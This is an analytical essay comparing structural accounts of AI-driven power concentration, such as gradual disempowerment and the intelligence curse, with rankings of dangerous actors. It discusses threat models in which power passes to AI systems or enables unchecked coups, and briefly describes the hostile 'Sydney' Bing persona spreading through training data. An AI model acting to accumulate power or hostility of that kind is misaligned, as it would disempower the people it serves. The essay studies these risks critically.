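# Structural accounts of AI power concentration and the case for and against ranking actors

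## What structural accounts claim and how rankings of actors differ

Artificial intelligence may take over much of the work that governments, armies and companies now need people to do. Many researchers worry that this will leave a few people or organisations in control of political and economic decisions, with fewer checks on them than today. This shift is called power concentration, and it could happen in very different ways.

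A president who wants to stay in office past her last legal term would once have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior civil servants to go along with her, and any of them might have refused. If AI systems loyal to her can do those people's jobs, she needs far fewer of them to agree. The danger comes from one person, so it mostly goes away if she resigns or dies in time.

Suppose nobody in a country is plotting to seize power. Elections are fair and the parties alternate in office. But AI does most of the paid work, so the government depends on taxes from a handful of very profitable companies, and machines fill most posts in the army and the police. Each new cabinet finds that schools and clinics no longer pay for themselves through later taxes, and that a general strike would disrupt very little. Successive governments cut funding for these services. Voters can remove the ministers,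 but their replacements face the same public finances.

A structural account attributes the danger to incentives and dependencies that affect whoever holds a position, regardless of their intentions. An actor-based ranking orders leaders, companies or states by how likely each is to use AI to gain unchecked power. Such a ranking can easily include the president, but in the country with the shrinking school budget there is nobody in particular to rank. Its citizens face a diffuse risk, meaning harm that results from many separate decisions, none of them intended to cause it.

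A structural risk need not be diffuse, though. If AI can replace soldiers, a coup becomes easier for any head of government who wants one. The change is structural, but the coup would be deliberate. Speed doesn't separate deliberate cases from unintended ones either. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes on LessWrong, sorts cases by whether humans or AIs end up with power and by whether anyone consciously sought that result. In the comments, the author gives two simplified examples. A cabal of politicians might follow a plan to dismantle a democracy over ten years. Or companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, because each is afraid to hold back, and most people might become disoriented within months without anyone having intended it.

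Stead and Hobbs's framework in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both the president and the country. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Extreme concentration requires that AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The routes to entrenchment they list include "unitary leadership", where a ruler no longer needs a coalition of officials, and "human redundancy", where people can no longer bargain with their labour, their spending or their military service. The definition is useful, but it always includes a holder of power, who may be hard to identify in a country where every cabinet drifts the same way.

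### An older argument about the state

Political theorists were arguing about this long before AI. The Marxists Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas had the best-known version of the argument in *New Left Review* in 1969 and 1970, after Miliband published *The State in Capitalist Society*. They agreed that the state in capitalist countries mainly protects the interests of those who own capital, but disagreed about why.

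Miliband had collected evidence that members of the business class sit in government and that the officials who run the rest of the state tend to share their social origins and milieu. Poulantzas granted that this evidence helped to undermine the idea of a neutral state, but he did not think it was the main point. He wrote that the interests of the state and of the dominant class coincide "by reason of the system itself", and that an official's class background matters less than belonging to the state apparatus. On that view, replacing finance ministry officials from banking families with officials from mining families would leave budgets much the same.

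In his 1970 reply, *The Capitalist State*, Miliband noted that he had himself written that a manager, whatever his aims, can achieve them only by making profits, but he conceded that he should perhaps have stressed such constraints more. He still thought Poulantzas had reduced the people who run the state to mere executants of "the system". He called this "structural super-determinism" and considered it politically dangerous. He argued that if objective structures determine everything, there is no real difference between a state under constitutional politicians and a state under fascists. The Comintern, the Moscow-led organisation of communist parties, had once reasoned in this way, and it fatally underestimated what a Nazi victory would mean for German workers. Miliband also described the opposite mistake of expecting an election and some changes of personnel to give the state an entirely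 new character.

Poulantzas had left the state some "relative autonomy" from the ruling class, though Miliband doubted that it was much. About six years after the book appeared, Poulantzas returned to the debate and complained that labels such as "structuralism" were vague. Jessop's *Dialogue of the Deaf* describes the exchange as a key reference point for English-language discussions of the state through the 1970s and 1980s.

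Miliband's worry applies almost unchanged to AI. If AI gave every government the same reason to neglect its citizens, an account based only on that reason would have to treat Denmark and North Korea as the same case.

### From accidents and misuse to structure

The distinction took hold in AI policy through a short article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts had been dividing the dangers of AI into misuse, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step in the chain of causes, and so to a culprit or a faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make choices.

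Their illustration is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and this helped to turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and the trains ran as designed. (Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

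The article also offers something close to a test, based on how much the danger would change if one person or organisation behaved differently. If the danger would drop sharply, attention to that agent makes sense. If it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. After an avalanche, the article suggests, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. The president fits the first case, since removing her removes most of the problem, while the country with the alternating parties seems to fit the second.

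Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a case that is harder to classify, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed poor machine vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The people who made that decision can be identified, but other engineers in the same position might well have made it too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post from January 2022, concedes that the category has vague boundaries if "structural risk" means risk in which structural causes are especially important. People still use the category, and *Beyond Accidents and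 Misuse* (Kilian 2024) is devoted to it.

The 2019 article mostly doesn't explain why such a situation should persist once people notice it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to explain this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which starts from a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Different people lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. Critch calls a process "robust" if it survives this sort of interference and "agent-agnostic" if it does not much matter who carries out which step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the idea and commented as tkgilbert, put it in terms of roles, saying that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, explains the outcome better than the conduct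 of particular firms.

Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without input from anyone else. For a long time people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court or a regulator that anything is wrong. Eventually the machines use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed by the companies. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce acts like a control loop, correcting any deviation from the path.

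This is thin evidence. Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their agreement shows what he means by "robust" but not that real economies behave this way. It is also not obvious why the proceeds would stop reaching human beings if the software does what the companies' owners want. Critch's best available answer is again competition, since a board that pauses to check what its software is doing loses business to boards that do not. Whether that pressure would be strong enough is an empirical question that can't be settled by the story.

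Critch explains more clearly than most what the two views imply in practice. Someone who focuses on agents will try to ensure that each company and AI system strongly prefers not to marginalise people, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways of interacting. He regards both efforts as valuable and arguably necessary, and compares the two views to chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. But he adds that correcting or shutting down one company at a time may not be enough, and may even be harder than changing the whole arrangement, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to leave a restaurant than to persuade one member to leave alone.

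### Two accounts, and who ends up with the power

Two works from 2025 apply this way of thinking to the dependence of states and companies on human work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. A version of the paper appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies will stop investing in people once AI produces their income, much as some oil-rich governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Both works rest on the observation that institutions treat ordinary people tolerably well largely because they need them, and that this need is not guaranteed to last.

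The accounts disagree about who ends up with the most power. In the intelligence curse, human elites do. Drago and Laine describe the powerful actors of the future as "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)", and most of the endings they sketch have human winners. The mildest resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but hardly anyone can improve their social position. In a worse one, AI trillionaires head a permanent aristocracy whose membership depends on how much capital each family held when AI replaced labour, so a person's standing might be traced to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

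Gradual disempowerment can happen without any person or group gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that economists have mostly worried about a small group of people gaining control, and they ask readers to also consider that much power may be "effectively handed over to AI systems, at the expense of humans". For example, a chief executive might delegate investment decisions to AI because rivals have done so, and the work might soon run too fast and on too large a scale for any person to oversee. A minister might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, then to draft them, and eventually to explain what the law is. The minister would still sign the bills, but both politicians and voters would have lost control of important decisions.

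*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* uses the term "power shift", rather than "concentration of power", for an outcome in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. A list of dangerous leaders and companies would not include this outcome, because everyone on the list would have lost power.

The two accounts overlap. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the possibility of rule by a narrow human elite, and Drago and Laine give extinction as their worst case, possibly through a slow drift towards AI power at the expense of human prosperity. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is an earlier essay that Drago and Laine reworked for their series. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.) Its author complains in a later note that many readers took the main concern to be inequality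 between humans, when it was humanity's collective position and capacity to act. The two accounts could even describe successive stages, in which human owners hold power at first and no human does later, though neither work presents them this way.

### Lists of actors that are not rankings

Both works name actors, but neither is a list of potential dictators. Drago and Laine say advanced AI will probably be controlled by the laboratories that build it, the states where those laboratories are based, and the companies that supply the raw materials, chips, robots and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues mention companies that resist regulation to protect future profits and states that race each other in AI research. They also mention private individuals who want less stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI, so their examples don't seem chosen to show who might seize power.

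Neither work ranks these actors by danger. Their lists describe positions, and both argue that whoever occupies one will feel the same pull. Neither says whether a chip manufacturer is more dangerous than a government, or gives the probabilities that some forecasters attach to particular kinds of actor.

Even so, occupants need not all behave alike. Drago and Laine expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to the intelligence curse, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it. This at least partly answers Miliband, because it lets the form of government make a difference. But it concerns how well institutions withstand a pressure, so it still doesn't rank actors by how likely they are to seize control.

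The two approaches therefore disagree about whether rankings of actors miss a risk and whether structural accounts offer too little to act on. Rankings miss a risk if governments and companies that need people less tend to treat them worse even under leaders of very different character, because removing the most dangerous actor on the list would then leave most of the danger in place. Whether structural accounts offer enough to act on depends on how often the same incentive has led to different results in different countries, and on whether anyone can predict what makes the difference.

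## The gradual disempowerment argument

In the first of their six claims, Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economies, governments and cultures as "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that these systems mostly produce what people want. They admit that the same systems can also produce genocide. But even the worst regimes have needed people to run them and tended to collapse if they ignored basic human needs for too long, a limit that AI could remove.

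The second claim is that institutions serve people for two reasons. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for one. The other is implicit alignment: institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and willing even when nobody is trying to steer the institutions. For example, someone buying a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who are mostly thinking about their own wages. They serve her because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody pays her to work.

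In the United States, payment for work has made up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because the first measures the economy by who earns the money and the second by who spends it. People do most of the producing and most of the buying, so companies mostly make things that people want. If payment for work fell to 10% of GDP, households would still have dividends, pensions and government benefits. But unless these grew enormously, households could not keep buying 70% of what the country produces, and companies would look for other customers.

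Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment may matter more than explicit control, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. The claim is hard to test for the same reason, since no modern country runs without human work.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), disputes the premise that government is fairly aligned today. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. If American government already works mainly for a minority, it is odd to call it fairly aligned and worry that AI will change that.

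I would not be a fatal objection even if Gilens and Page were right.

If ordinary voters had so little influence and American governments still ran schools and hospitals for them, something besides voting was probably responsible. Implicit alignment is one candidate, and another is that rich and poor Americans often want the same policies. The essay is more persuasive about what happens later, because institutions that already correct their mistakes badly would have a harder time correcting this one.

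### Taxes, soldiers and judges

The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken when institutions rely less on people. Strikes are a clear example, because they work only when the employer needs the strikers. Voting is different, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. The argument therefore needs the most support when applied to the state, where Kulveit and colleagues look at taxes, the security forces and the legal system.

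A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. A government funded mainly by AI companies would need its citizens less, like the governments that cut school funding in the earlier example. The usual comparison is with oil-funded states, though researchers dispute how much of those states' behaviour oil explains.

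But a government with a motive to neglect people still has to win elections. Pensioners pay little tax on work and do not serve in the army, yet parties in rich democracies court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that those votes count only as long as soldiers, officials and judges respect the result, and that AI could replace these people too.

Security forces restrain a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the population it recruits them from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints. They might also let a government detect and break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter, which would take away revolution as a last resort.

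Automating the army seems the most serious of the three changes because it takes away workers' means of forcing a government to please them, whereas losing their tax revenue only gives it less reason to. How much of this work AI can do today is a separate question.

Laws protect citizens partly because other people write, interpret and enforce them, and those people can use their discretion. If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, the law might become too intricate for anyone to use without help from AI. A woman appealing against the loss of her disability benefit might need one system to explain what another had decided, and would have no way of judging either. On its own this worries me less than the other two changes would suggest,

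 because most people already need a lawyer to fight such a case, and many cannot afford one. Cheap legal advice from AI could leave them better off.

None of these changes requires a government to abolish elections. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, even as citizens lost most of their ability to make the state do anything it would not otherwise do.

The fourth claim is that AI will pursue the harmful rewards that institutions already offer. An industry that struggles to recruit because people disapprove of it could staff itself with AI. Companies already test which content keeps people scrolling, and AI could search far more widely for such content.

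Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always needed human hosts, so a doctrine that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could sustain such a doctrine with few believers. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts and news stories entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. They acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that a pattern can spread through training data, but it doesn't show that an ideology can outlive its followers.

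### Why it is hard to refuse

So far the argument covers only what would happen if institutions came to need people less, but it must also cover why they would let that happen.

Companies' reasons for replacing workers with AI are mostly about cost. An accountant takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire people, but few equivalent rules apply when they use AI. If students expect AI to do accountancy in ten years, fewer of them will study it, and firms will spend less on training those who do. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate.

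Governments fear falling behind other states and want cheaper administration. AI officials, if the government can control them, also don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Individuals may enjoy the patience and affection that AI companions offer. As more of social life runs through AI, people who avoid using it may become isolated.

All of these are reasons to adopt AI, but people can decline to act on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that selection favors those who adopt it: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

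Two hypothetical insurance companies both use AI to price policies. The owner of one insists that an experienced employee check every quote, which takes a day. The other sends quotes within seconds, and customers gradually switch to it. The careful owner never changes her mind, but her company shrinks and eventually closes. Ten years later nobody in the industry checks quotes, although no manager has become greedier or more careless.

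This step means the argument doesn't require anyone to act maliciously. The industry changes because some companies survive and others don't, so replacing a bad manager with a good one achieves little if the company then fails. A ranking of insurers by how responsibly their managers behave might even predict which would close first.

### Where selection is weak

The sentence about displacement comes from the paper's summary. In the more cautious body of the paper, companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" be at a disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. The difference matters because the summary's unqualified claim holds only under fairly demanding conditions.

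The argument holds only if removing people gives a company an advantage beyond that of using AI. If the fast insurer badly misprices hurricane risk, one bad season could bankrupt it and leave the market to the careful one. The advantage also has to outweigh everything else that keeps a company alive, such as a famous brand or a good location. The argument also fails if someone can change the rules for everyone. If the law required a human check on every quote, no insurer would lose customers by doing one.

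These conditions probably hold in many crowded, lightly regulated markets, but they don't hold for a company without serious rivals. A regional water monopoly could employ people in its control rooms for decades and pass the cost on to its customers. Its shareholders might push for automation, since investors generally prefer businesses that can grow without hiring, but a founder who holds most of the votes can ignore them.

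Selection between states is even weaker. Companies often go bankrupt, but states are now rarely conquered, and a government can perform terribly for decades without losing power. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea by almost any economic measure, but the Kim family still rules it. A rich country with secure borders could presumably keep human judges and police officers and accept somewhat slower growth.

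Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. They cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". That may be right over a long enough period, but only if the powerful countries use their advantage to coerce the others or drive them out of markets. The argument gives little indication of how long a well-defended democracy could hold out.

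A secure ruler would still feel some of the pressure. Cheap administration and obedient soldiers are attractive even without a foreign rival, and ambitious officials may automate their departments to impress their superiors. But a secure ruler can resist these temptations without losing office and can decide what officials are promoted for, so it matters a great deal who the ruler is.

The selection argument is therefore weakest where power is already concentrated. A small insurer in a competitive market has little choice, but a dominant AI company or a nuclear-armed state has quite a lot. If one company or government defeated all its rivals, the competitive pressure would largely disappear and the outcome would depend on what the winner wanted. Ranking actors is most useful in these cases.

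### How the problem could spread

The fifth claim is that trouble in one system makes trouble in the others more likely. The connections between systems can limit harm, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they carry harmful influence just as readily. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both politicians and the public.

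"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that fixing a problem in one area can create a problem in another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy things again, but they now rely on a state that no longer depends on them, which gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more influence over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power makes the state more vulnerable to any effects AI has had on public opinion.

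These are good reasons to distrust any single remedy, but they don't establish that things will get worse overall. If the connections between systems are neutral, companies can use them to corrupt a democracy, but a healthy democracy can also use them to rein in companies. Predicting a decline requires the further premise that all three systems have reasons to rely less on people, so the argument again depends on competitive pressure and is subject to its limits. Once a decline has begun, the feedback could make it much faster.

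The sixth claim is that if all these systems drift away from people together, humanity will probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper distinguishes a milder form of disempowerment from a more extreme one.

In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today while their share of control shrinks. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people live on dividends or government payments. The economy grows quickly, and more and more of its activity serves AI operations. The cultural comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the countries around them.

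In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only human customers use. Entertainment in virtual worlds could be almost free while food and housing become unaffordable. The state might treat human involvement in its decisions as a security risk and remove it.

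The paper is less convincing about how people would go from living comfortably without control to being unable to meet their basic needs. A tiny share of an enormous economy could still feed everyone, so people would have to lose their property and their claims on the state, as well as their jobs, before they went hungry. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how resources are used. Someone who lived well in such a world might reasonably disagree, at least if they had little say in how things were run before.

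Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI is not in itself permanent disempowerment. People would also have to lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back, and each stage requires separate evidence. A company that lets AI choose whom to hire has delegated an important decision, but it could take that decision back next month if it still had managers who knew how to interview. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on there being a point after which such reversals are no longer possible, and nobody has shown where that point lies.

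### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that scenarios of this kind leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to technology. His main complaint is that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces a change, as when companies grow richer by replacing workers and use the money to lobby for looser rules, and omit feedback that counteracts it, as when laid-off workers elect a government that tightens the rules. He thinks this makes the scenarios unlikely to unfold as described.

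He traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, which makes people onlookers. But people have resisted new technology. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and in the early 1830s farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, US screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which might make them better at organising.

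Jedlička expects opposing political blocs to form, one made up of people who live off the AI industry and the other of people who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger labour protections, might absorb the shock better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party could control the pace of adoption more tightly. He coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect an AI breakthrough. This break could come before the breakthrough and prevent it.

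The charge that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback goes too far, at least for Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss regulation, redistribution, protest and revolution, and give reasons why each might fail. A fairer complaint is that they give much more attention to these failures than to the conditions under which resistance might work. The charge of determinism also needs qualifying. In their account, people have so little room mainly because of competition, which is a social process. The real disagreement is about how strong that competition is. Jedlička's point about diverging regions is relevant because it suggests that states can differ for a long time without the slower adopters disappearing.

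His historical examples support his case less well. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts, and people would lose that kind of power as AI improved. These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance would still work once nobody needed the people resisting.

Resistance looks much more likely to succeed if it comes early. If AI took over office work well before it could replace soldiers and police officers, the government would still need human beings to control millions of angry people, and some of those soldiers and officers would be relatives of people who had lost their jobs. If automated security forces came first, the same angry people would have far less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues assume the second sequence when they say that AI could make protest ineffective,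 but they give little reason to expect it.

Jedlička does not claim that conflict would turn out well, since a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. He therefore disagrees with those scenarios less than his criticism of their plausibility suggests, and his argument leaves open whether the unrest would come in time.

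Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate against it. They answer "not necessarily," because the pressures spill over from one system to another. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would be spending part of those profits on changing the law and the voters' minds.

The early stages might also be pleasant. In the paper's simplified illustrative model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would have little reason to protest while wages were rising. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, likewise see the danger in the fact that no single change appears catastrophic.

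Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a more specific reason why governments might fail to respond, even without malice. AI systems that select news for attention would push officials towards visible emergencies and away from slow, structural problems. Each emergency would use up money and staff. Economists who could forecast a systemic crisis would leave a ministry that kept interrupting their work, and after enough departures the ministry could no longer plan ahead or challenge AI recommendations. The AI systems would go on applying the values people gave them years earlier.

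In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and within 25 to 35 years under standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These timelines result from how the model links its mechanisms, so they are not a forecast. Since those mechanisms only reinforce one another, Jedlička's criticism applies better to Sahoo than to the paper he was criticizing. Sahoo's account of ministries losing their experts is plausible without the simulation.

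CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the thesis to a general audience in October 2026. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in workplaces, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top" of the list. Chooi added that many people feel powerless because a solution would take great effort from the whole of society. This feeling explains inaction better than ignorance does. A person can understand the problem and still use AI at work, because refusing would lose her a promotion and change nothing else.

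Governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind, and their record is mixed. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely succeeded. They have acted much more slowly on climate change, which they have understood for decades. An agreement to give up the gains from AI looks more like the climate case, since breaking it would bring large and immediate benefits.

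The paper therefore only partly answers Jedlička's objection. It gives good reasons why people might notice the harm and still fail to coordinate, especially if they tackle one system at a time. But it doesn't show that they would fail, and the prediction that those who resist will be displaced requires showing something close to that. People have the best chance of coordinating while governments still need their citizens' work and soldiers can still refuse orders, which may also be when the harm is hardest to see.

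## The intelligence curse argument

Kulveit and colleagues explain neglect mainly by what happens to institutions that refuse to automate. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* starts earlier, with the return a government or company gets from spending money on people. It argues that powerful actors, meaning states, companies and bureaucracies that command large resources, have two reasons to look after people. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or credibly threatening a revolt.

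A government that pays for a university can expect the graduates to earn more and pay more tax. A technology company that does its programmers' laundry earns nothing from the laundry, but it may keep a programmer who would otherwise leave for a competitor. If AI could write the software and fill the treasury, both could save money by stopping. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful actors invest in ordinary people because people bring them revenue or can affect their hold on power.
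2. Once AI can do almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people, powerful actors will get their revenue from AI.
3. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons will let a government detect and defeat almost any revolt.
4. Powerful actors will therefore have no self-interested reason to invest in people.
5. They will therefore stop investing, and most people will be unable to support themselves.

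Even if the first three claims are true, a self-interested reason may remain. Surveillance and drones help a government against a revolt, but they don't stop anyone from voting, so the argument as it stands covers only autocracies. In an early version of the essay, now marked as out of date, Drago wrote that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse". A reader asked whether democracy would last. If elites accept it because free and educated citizens make them richer, they might stop accepting it once citizens no longer make them richer.

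### How AI would empty a company

The argument also depends on AI replacing workers, not just helping them. Laptops made office analysts more productive but couldn't write their reports for them. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They call the result "pyramid replacement", because a large white-collar company has many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top.

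At first nobody loses a job, but the company hires fewer graduates because its existing juniors get more done. As the AI systems improve and those juniors are promoted, it stops hiring at entry level altogether. Managers soon supervise more AI systems than people, but the company puts off mass layoffs because they would look bad, until a recession or a poor quarter forces it to make them. Later systems do the work of middle and senior managers, and only the executives remain. In the last stage, which the essay presents as its most speculative, the boards of some companies replace the chief executive too.

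On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, the two authors gave three reasons for expecting this order: AI was getting good at short tasks sooner than at long ones, companies can shrink their junior staff without firing anyone, and executives are unlikely to cut their own jobs first. They thought they were most likely to be wrong about the middle, since AI might make management much easier while companies still needed many people for basic work. They also expected delays, so that if AGI arrived in 2027, most people would still have jobs in 2028.

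Regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process, and some senior jobs depend on prestige or personal relationships. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) covers another barrier, tacit knowledge, which is know-how that workers use but can't easily write down.

The order in which AI displaces workers affects who would resist, though it may not change the outcome. If graduates are displaced first, the people with the most to lose are young and have few savings, while senior staff keep their salaries and may own shares that are rising in value. Jedlička's hope that skilled workers will organise looks weaker if the most influential of them are the last to suffer.

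Pyramid replacement would also change what money can buy. An investor who wants a new drug today has to find good chemists. She may not be able to tell which ones are good, and the best may care more about their own research than about the salary she offers. If AI can do the chemistry, she can buy as many copies of the best AI chemist as she can afford. Drago and Laine conclude that people who start with wealth will no longer need talented outsiders, who will lose their main way of moving up. They think politics may be one of the least affected careers, because most people will probably want human politicians and politicians set the rules. They should give this exception more attention, because politicians can also set taxes.

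People might still find some work in an economy where AI was better at everything. As long as computing power is limited, it can be profitable to use AI for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people, which economists call comparative advantage. Drago cut a 1,500-word reply to this argument from his early essay. The published series relies instead on the researcher Matthew Barnett, who points out that people have to eat and AI systems don't. Competition with AI could therefore push wages below what a person needs to stay alive, even if jobs exist. Although Drago and Laine cite Barnett in support, he thinks wages probably won't fall that far in the next two decades. He guesses that the chance is roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

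### Who collects the rent

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from controlling something scarce rather than from producing more. An oil-rich government collects rent when it sells crude at many times the cost of pumping it. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI companies will become "the new rentiers". Every business and government that wants to replace its workers would have to pay these companies, which would also try to take over whole industries themselves. OpenAI originally planned to share its profits above a certain limit with the world, but by April 2025 it was changing its structure to remove that limit.

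Governments would then rely on company taxes. In 2022 these provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for government accounts to start looking more like an oil state's. This would be good evidence that governments needed workers less, but it wouldn't show that governments had begun to neglect them.

The rent from AI is less certain than the rent from oil. An AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a stronger or cheaper one, whereas an oil field doesn't become obsolete when somebody finds a better one. An AI company therefore has to keep spending on research to stay in business. If several companies sold models of about the same quality, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the gains would go to customers.

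The main argument can survive this objection. Land, energy, chips and data centres would still be scarce, and a government could fund itself by taxing landlords and power companies as well as it could by taxing AI companies. But without the rent claim, there is less reason to rank AI companies near the top.

Some readers also doubt the oil side of the comparison. A commenter on LessWrong told Drago and Laine that he did not believe the standard story about oil, and that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove anything. They replied by citing political scientists who blame the resource curse on rulers' incentives. On the Limitless Podcast, they described the curse as an analogy and not their only evidence.

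They nevertheless expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it will keep improving, will not run out and can replace the people who run the state. A government whose oil is running out has a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them, but a government that relies on AI would not have this reason. Drago granted in the early essay that chips and electricity can run short, but he expected computing to get cheaper and energy greener. A country that imports its chips might still want skilled people at home in case a foreign government cut off the supply.

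As AI continues to improve, it leaves people with fewer tasks that it can't do, but it should also make food, medicine and housing cheaper to provide. A commenter objected that the account assumes AI will stop improving just when it can do every job but is not yet dangerous. Drago and Laine denied this, saying they expect AI to keep improving and see no reason why that would bring the jobs back.

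The most important difference between AI and oil is that AI could replace officials and soldiers. A president who lives on oil money still needs engineers to run the wells, clerks to run the ministries and troops to guard the pipelines, and any of them can refuse to work. AI could remove a ruler's need for these people as well as for taxpayers.

### Jobs that people want people to do

Many parents would never leave a small child with a machine, however good it was. People also buy paintings because they like the painter. If such preferences last, people will keep some jobs even when AI can do them better.

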